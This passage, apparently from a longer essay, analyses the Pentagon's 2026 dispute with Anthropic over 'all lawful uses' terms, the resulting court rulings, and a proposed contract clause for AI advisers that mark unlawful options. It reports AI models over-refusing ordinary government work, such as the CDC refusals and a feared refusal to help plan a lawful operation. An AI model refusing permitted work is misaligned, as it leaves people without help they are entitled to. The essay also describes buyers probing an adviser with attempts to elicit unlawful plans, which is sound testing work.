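In the worked example with many permissive rivals, the norm against presenting unlawful options was worth keeping only if it saved a vendor at least $2.2m of liability a year. Suppose a government agency offers that vendor a contract with a margin of $1.5m a year. If the agency requires the norm, the threshold falls to $0.7m. If the agency requires the vendor to drop the norm, the threshold rises to $3.7m. A vendor that avoids $2m of liability a year would therefore keep the norm only if the agency required it, while one that avoids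 $3m would drop the norm only if the agency required that.

The Pentagon has tried to remove an AI vendor's restrictions, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large buyer can apply.

### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department saw no security risk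 in these bans at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic, a vendor known for its principles, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

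Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every departmental contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree to the term.

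Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't comply, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed the department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal notices under two statutes reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning the department's negotiator emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract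 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

A buyer that dislikes a vendor's terms can normally buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department do so. Hegseth's order went further and threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2bn would be ten times the July agreement's maximum value. A vendor deciding whether to refuse a government's terms would have to weigh losses like these as well as the loss of the contract.

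Anthropic could afford to keep its restrictions. The appeals court that later ruled against the company noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900bn since the exclusion. A small vendor with the same principles might have dropped them or closed.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. As a result, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s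 Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
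| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
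| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she saw no reason to suspect that it would go on to sabotage its own model. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she accepted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have required the department to buy Claude.

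The majority in Washington thought the two rulings could coexist, because the word "adversary" implies hostility and FASCSA doesn't use it. That difference in wording explains why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, since both applied the First Amendment to the same events.

### Why the majority treated refusals as a risk

FASCSA covers manipulation that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects how a product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quote enough of the opinion to follow the majority's argument:

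1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this training changes how Claude works.
2. Such training is a form of manipulation. Katsas called it a "certainty" that Anthropic would manipulate Claude, not just a risk.
3. Anthropic's motives don't matter under the statute, and Katsas accepted that they were noble.
4. Claude had already refused tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation.
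5. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

The evidence for the fourth step is thin. Refusals occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports that Anthropic submitted. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

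Lin's findings also conflict with the fifth step. She found that the two bans existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers test every new model first. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

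Still, the department's fear had some basis. No test covers every situation, so a model that has behaved well in a thousand exercises could refuse in the next one. But all the large vendors train their models to refuse some requests, so their models carry the same risk.

The majority's reasoning could therefore also apply to the norm against presenting unlawful options. A vendor that trains its model not to write plans for discharging waste water illegally has changed the model as deliberately as Anthropic did. The department would still have to show a risk to national security. Refusing to write such plans would hardly create one, but a model that misclassified a lawful military operation as illegal and refused to help plan it might well do so.

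The ruling reaches beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the government could now designate a software company simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Henderson warned that contractors would have to agree to the department's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat". She would have read "manipulate" in the statute to cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the verbs before it.

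On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No decision had emerged by early December, so the department could still exclude Claude.

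### What rival vendors agreed to

Other vendors took over the work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" term in all such contracts, though the exact wording may differ between companies.

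OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It now describes limits that look at least as strict as Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI says its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions".

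It is puzzling that the department blacklisted one company over two bans but accepted similar bans from another. The contracts may differ in who interprets them. If OpenAI's limits only rule out what the department already considers unlawful, or let the department judge when a use counts as mass surveillance, they barely restrict it. Amodei seems to have suspected something similar, since he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

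The department may have objected less to Anthropic's terms than to its public criticism. Lin reached that conclusion, and OpenAI's contract gives it some support. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, pointing out that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

If the first explanation is right, competition can weaken a restriction without removing it from the contract. A vendor can announce the same ban as its rival but win the business by letting the customer interpret it. An AI adviser could likewise promise never to plan a crime but accept the client's word about what is criminal.

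Harris and Cho report that after the dispute, contractors became more cautious about using Anthropic's products, while public use of Claude surged. Some people evidently liked the company's stand, which fits the prediction that clients will pay for restraint. But these new users may have been reacting to the politics or the publicity, and choosing a vendor that opposes mass surveillance is different from choosing one that withholds options from them.

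### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for much of the federal government. In August 2025 it arranged to supply Claude to all three branches, but it suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. In March 2026 it published a draft standard clause for AI contracts, under which an AI system "must not refuse" on the basis of its vendor's discretionary policies. The GSA dropped this wording in a second draft in June, and the final clause took effect on 19 October.

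The March wording could have gone further than the Pentagon's demand. "All lawful uses" limits what a vendor may forbid in its contract, but a vendor could accept that term and still supply an overcautious model that often refuses requests. The CDC had that problem even though nobody at Anthropic had meant to obstruct its work. A rule against refusals covers the model's answers directly, so it would help an agency whose staff often encounter over-refusals.

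However, the March wording would also have covered some refusals that most people would want to keep. If an official asked for a plan to dump a government laboratory's waste in a river and hide it from inspectors, a model that declined would be following a discretionary policy. The March sentence, read literally and by itself, would have forbidden that refusal, although the GSA surely didn't intend to buy help with crimes.

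Careless drafting created that risk, and a few words limiting the rule to lawful requests would have removed it. The June draft avoided the problem by leaving the rule out. Without it, an agency that dislikes a refusal has to negotiate with the vendor or switch to another, as a private company would.

### What "all lawful uses" leaves in place

The Pentagon and the GSA both wanted fewer refusals, but neither asked for an adviser that would present unlawful options, so their demands don't show that a government wants help breaking the law. Read literally, the Pentagon's term excludes such help, since a plan for a crime is not a lawful use.

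The term would still change what an adviser may withhold. A government could have lawful reasons for asking about almost any crime.

| Request from an official | Is the use lawful? | Could the vendor forbid it under "all lawful uses"? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the penalty if this base discharges its waste illegally? | Yes | No |
| How might a contractor hide such a discharge from our inspectors? | Yes, for an investigator | No |
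| Write a plan to hide this base's own discharge from inspectors | No | Yes |

Under this term, a vendor could no longer stop the customer from asking about unlawful options and their consequences, but it could still forbid requests for help carrying them out. This is close to the narrower norm of refusing only to assist. The investigator's request is the difficult one, because a realistic answer would contain much the same text as a criminal's plan, and the vendor has to trust the customer's stated purpose.

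### Who decides what is lawful

A manufacturer that misjudges the law can expect a regulator or a court to correct it. But when the buyer is the state, the official who wants something done usually gets the first legal opinion from lawyers in the same government, and a secret programme may never reach a court. The vendor can't easily check whether its product is being used lawfully either, since it may not see the prompts.

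The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Katsas likewise concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance the dangers of military AI. This argument is strong against a vendor that wants to approve individual operations, because nobody elected its managers and they know less about the situation than the officials do.

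Anthropic's supporters reply that the law may be out of date. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people against AI surveillance. If officials can lawfully buy or collect huge amounts of personal data because nobody expected a machine to read it all, then "all lawful uses" permits things that legislators never considered. A vendor's ban can prevent those uses until legislators decide, though it gives the vendor no additional democratic authority.

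Neither argument gives a government a reason to want unlawful options. Both leave open what an adviser should do when an official is wrong about the law. Hegseth's order to contractors is an example, since the government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed it. There is no sign that Hegseth had asked an AI adviser beforehand, but one that listed his options that day and marked this one as unlawful would have given him useful advice.

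The designations themselves would have been harder to label as lawful or unlawful. Lin found one unlawful, while two appeal judges found the other lawful and a third disagreed. An adviser asked about them in February could at best have explained that § 3252 seemed to require a hostile motive, and that FASCSA was broader and largely open to argument. An adviser that refused to discuss any option that might be illegal would have withheld both, including the one later upheld in court.

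A government that buys an AI adviser needs one that says when it is unsure whether an option is lawful. It also needs someone who can resolve that doubt, other than the official who asked the question. Many governments already have suitable people, such as inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside an agency. A vendor is a poor substitute because it knows little about the facts, and its judgement of what is lawful may reflect what it would like the law to be.

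### A clause that would protect the norm

A buyer that wanted to protect the narrower norm could write it into the contract. The clause would need to contain something like the following terms:

1. The adviser marks any option that would probably break the law, names the law and says how confident it is.
2. It may state the published penalties, but it leaves unlawful options out of any ranking.
3. It does not plan an unlawful option, prepare documents for one or help to conceal one.
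4. It tells the user when it has withheld something.
5. It answers lawful requests, including questions about fines and inspections.
6. Someone outside the team that made the request settles disputes about what is lawful.

If a company used this clause, its plant manager would learn that discharging the waste is illegal and carries an $8m penalty. He would not get a comparison of the $1.6m expected cost with the price of treatment, or a plan for avoiding inspectors. The fifth term matters as much as the third, because without it the vendor could comply by refusing every request that mentions a river.

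Investigators would need an exception to the third term. The buyer could name in advance the staff who may ask for realistic criminal plans, keep a record of their requests and have an auditor read a sample of them. A company that tests its own defences against fraud would need the same arrangement. The exception is the easiest part of the clause to abuse, because a manager who wants a discharge plan has a reason to join the list.

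The buyer would have to test the adviser before paying for it, and again after each update. If the adviser writes no unlawful plan in 500 varied attempts to elicit one, the buyer can be about 95% confident that it would do so less than 0.6% of the time on similar requests. Employees may still find wordings that the testers didn't. The buyer should also test the adviser on lawful questions and reduce the vendor's fee for failures on either set, so that the vendor can't improve one result by worsening the other.

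No public or private buyer appears to have published a clause like this. The limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out particular uses but don't require the model to mark unlawful options. Microsoft's draft code of conduct is a vendor's plan for its own models, not a buyer's requirement. Companies usually keep their contracts confidential, so a few cautious legal departments may have negotiated something similar.

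### How far such a clause would reach

Vendors can give one large customer a different model from everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, which was less restricted than its commercial models because the customer wanted it to be. A vendor could also sell a restricted model to an agency that required one and a less restricted model to the manufacturer. A protective clause would then preserve the norm for the agency's staff but not in the wider market.

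The ban on Anthropic suggests how a government could extend a clause beyond its own staff. The ban reaches contractors through a standard term that forbids them to use the excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review says it is unclear whether this covers a contractor's accounting or personnel software, and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A rule requiring contractors to use advisers that never plan crimes could have a similar effect. A manufacturer that supplies the military might find it simpler to buy one restrained adviser for the whole company than to keep a second for its other work.

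Such a clause would also protect vendors from the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. The department objected to refusals it hadn't wanted and couldn't predict. It would find it much harder to call a refusal a supply risk if its own contract had required the vendor to train the model to refuse.

The main weakness is that a buyer can waive a term it wrote. An agency head or chief executive who wants an unlawful option can order staff to ignore the clause, or leave it out of the next contract. The clause would be harder to waive if someone else could enforce it. A bank could make it a condition of a loan to the manufacturer, or an insurer could charge more for pollution cover without it. Both stand to lose money if the manufacturer pays an $8m penalty, and neither would get the full saving from skipping treatment. They could check which adviser the company had bought, but could not easily find out whether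 the plant manager also had a downloaded model on his laptop.
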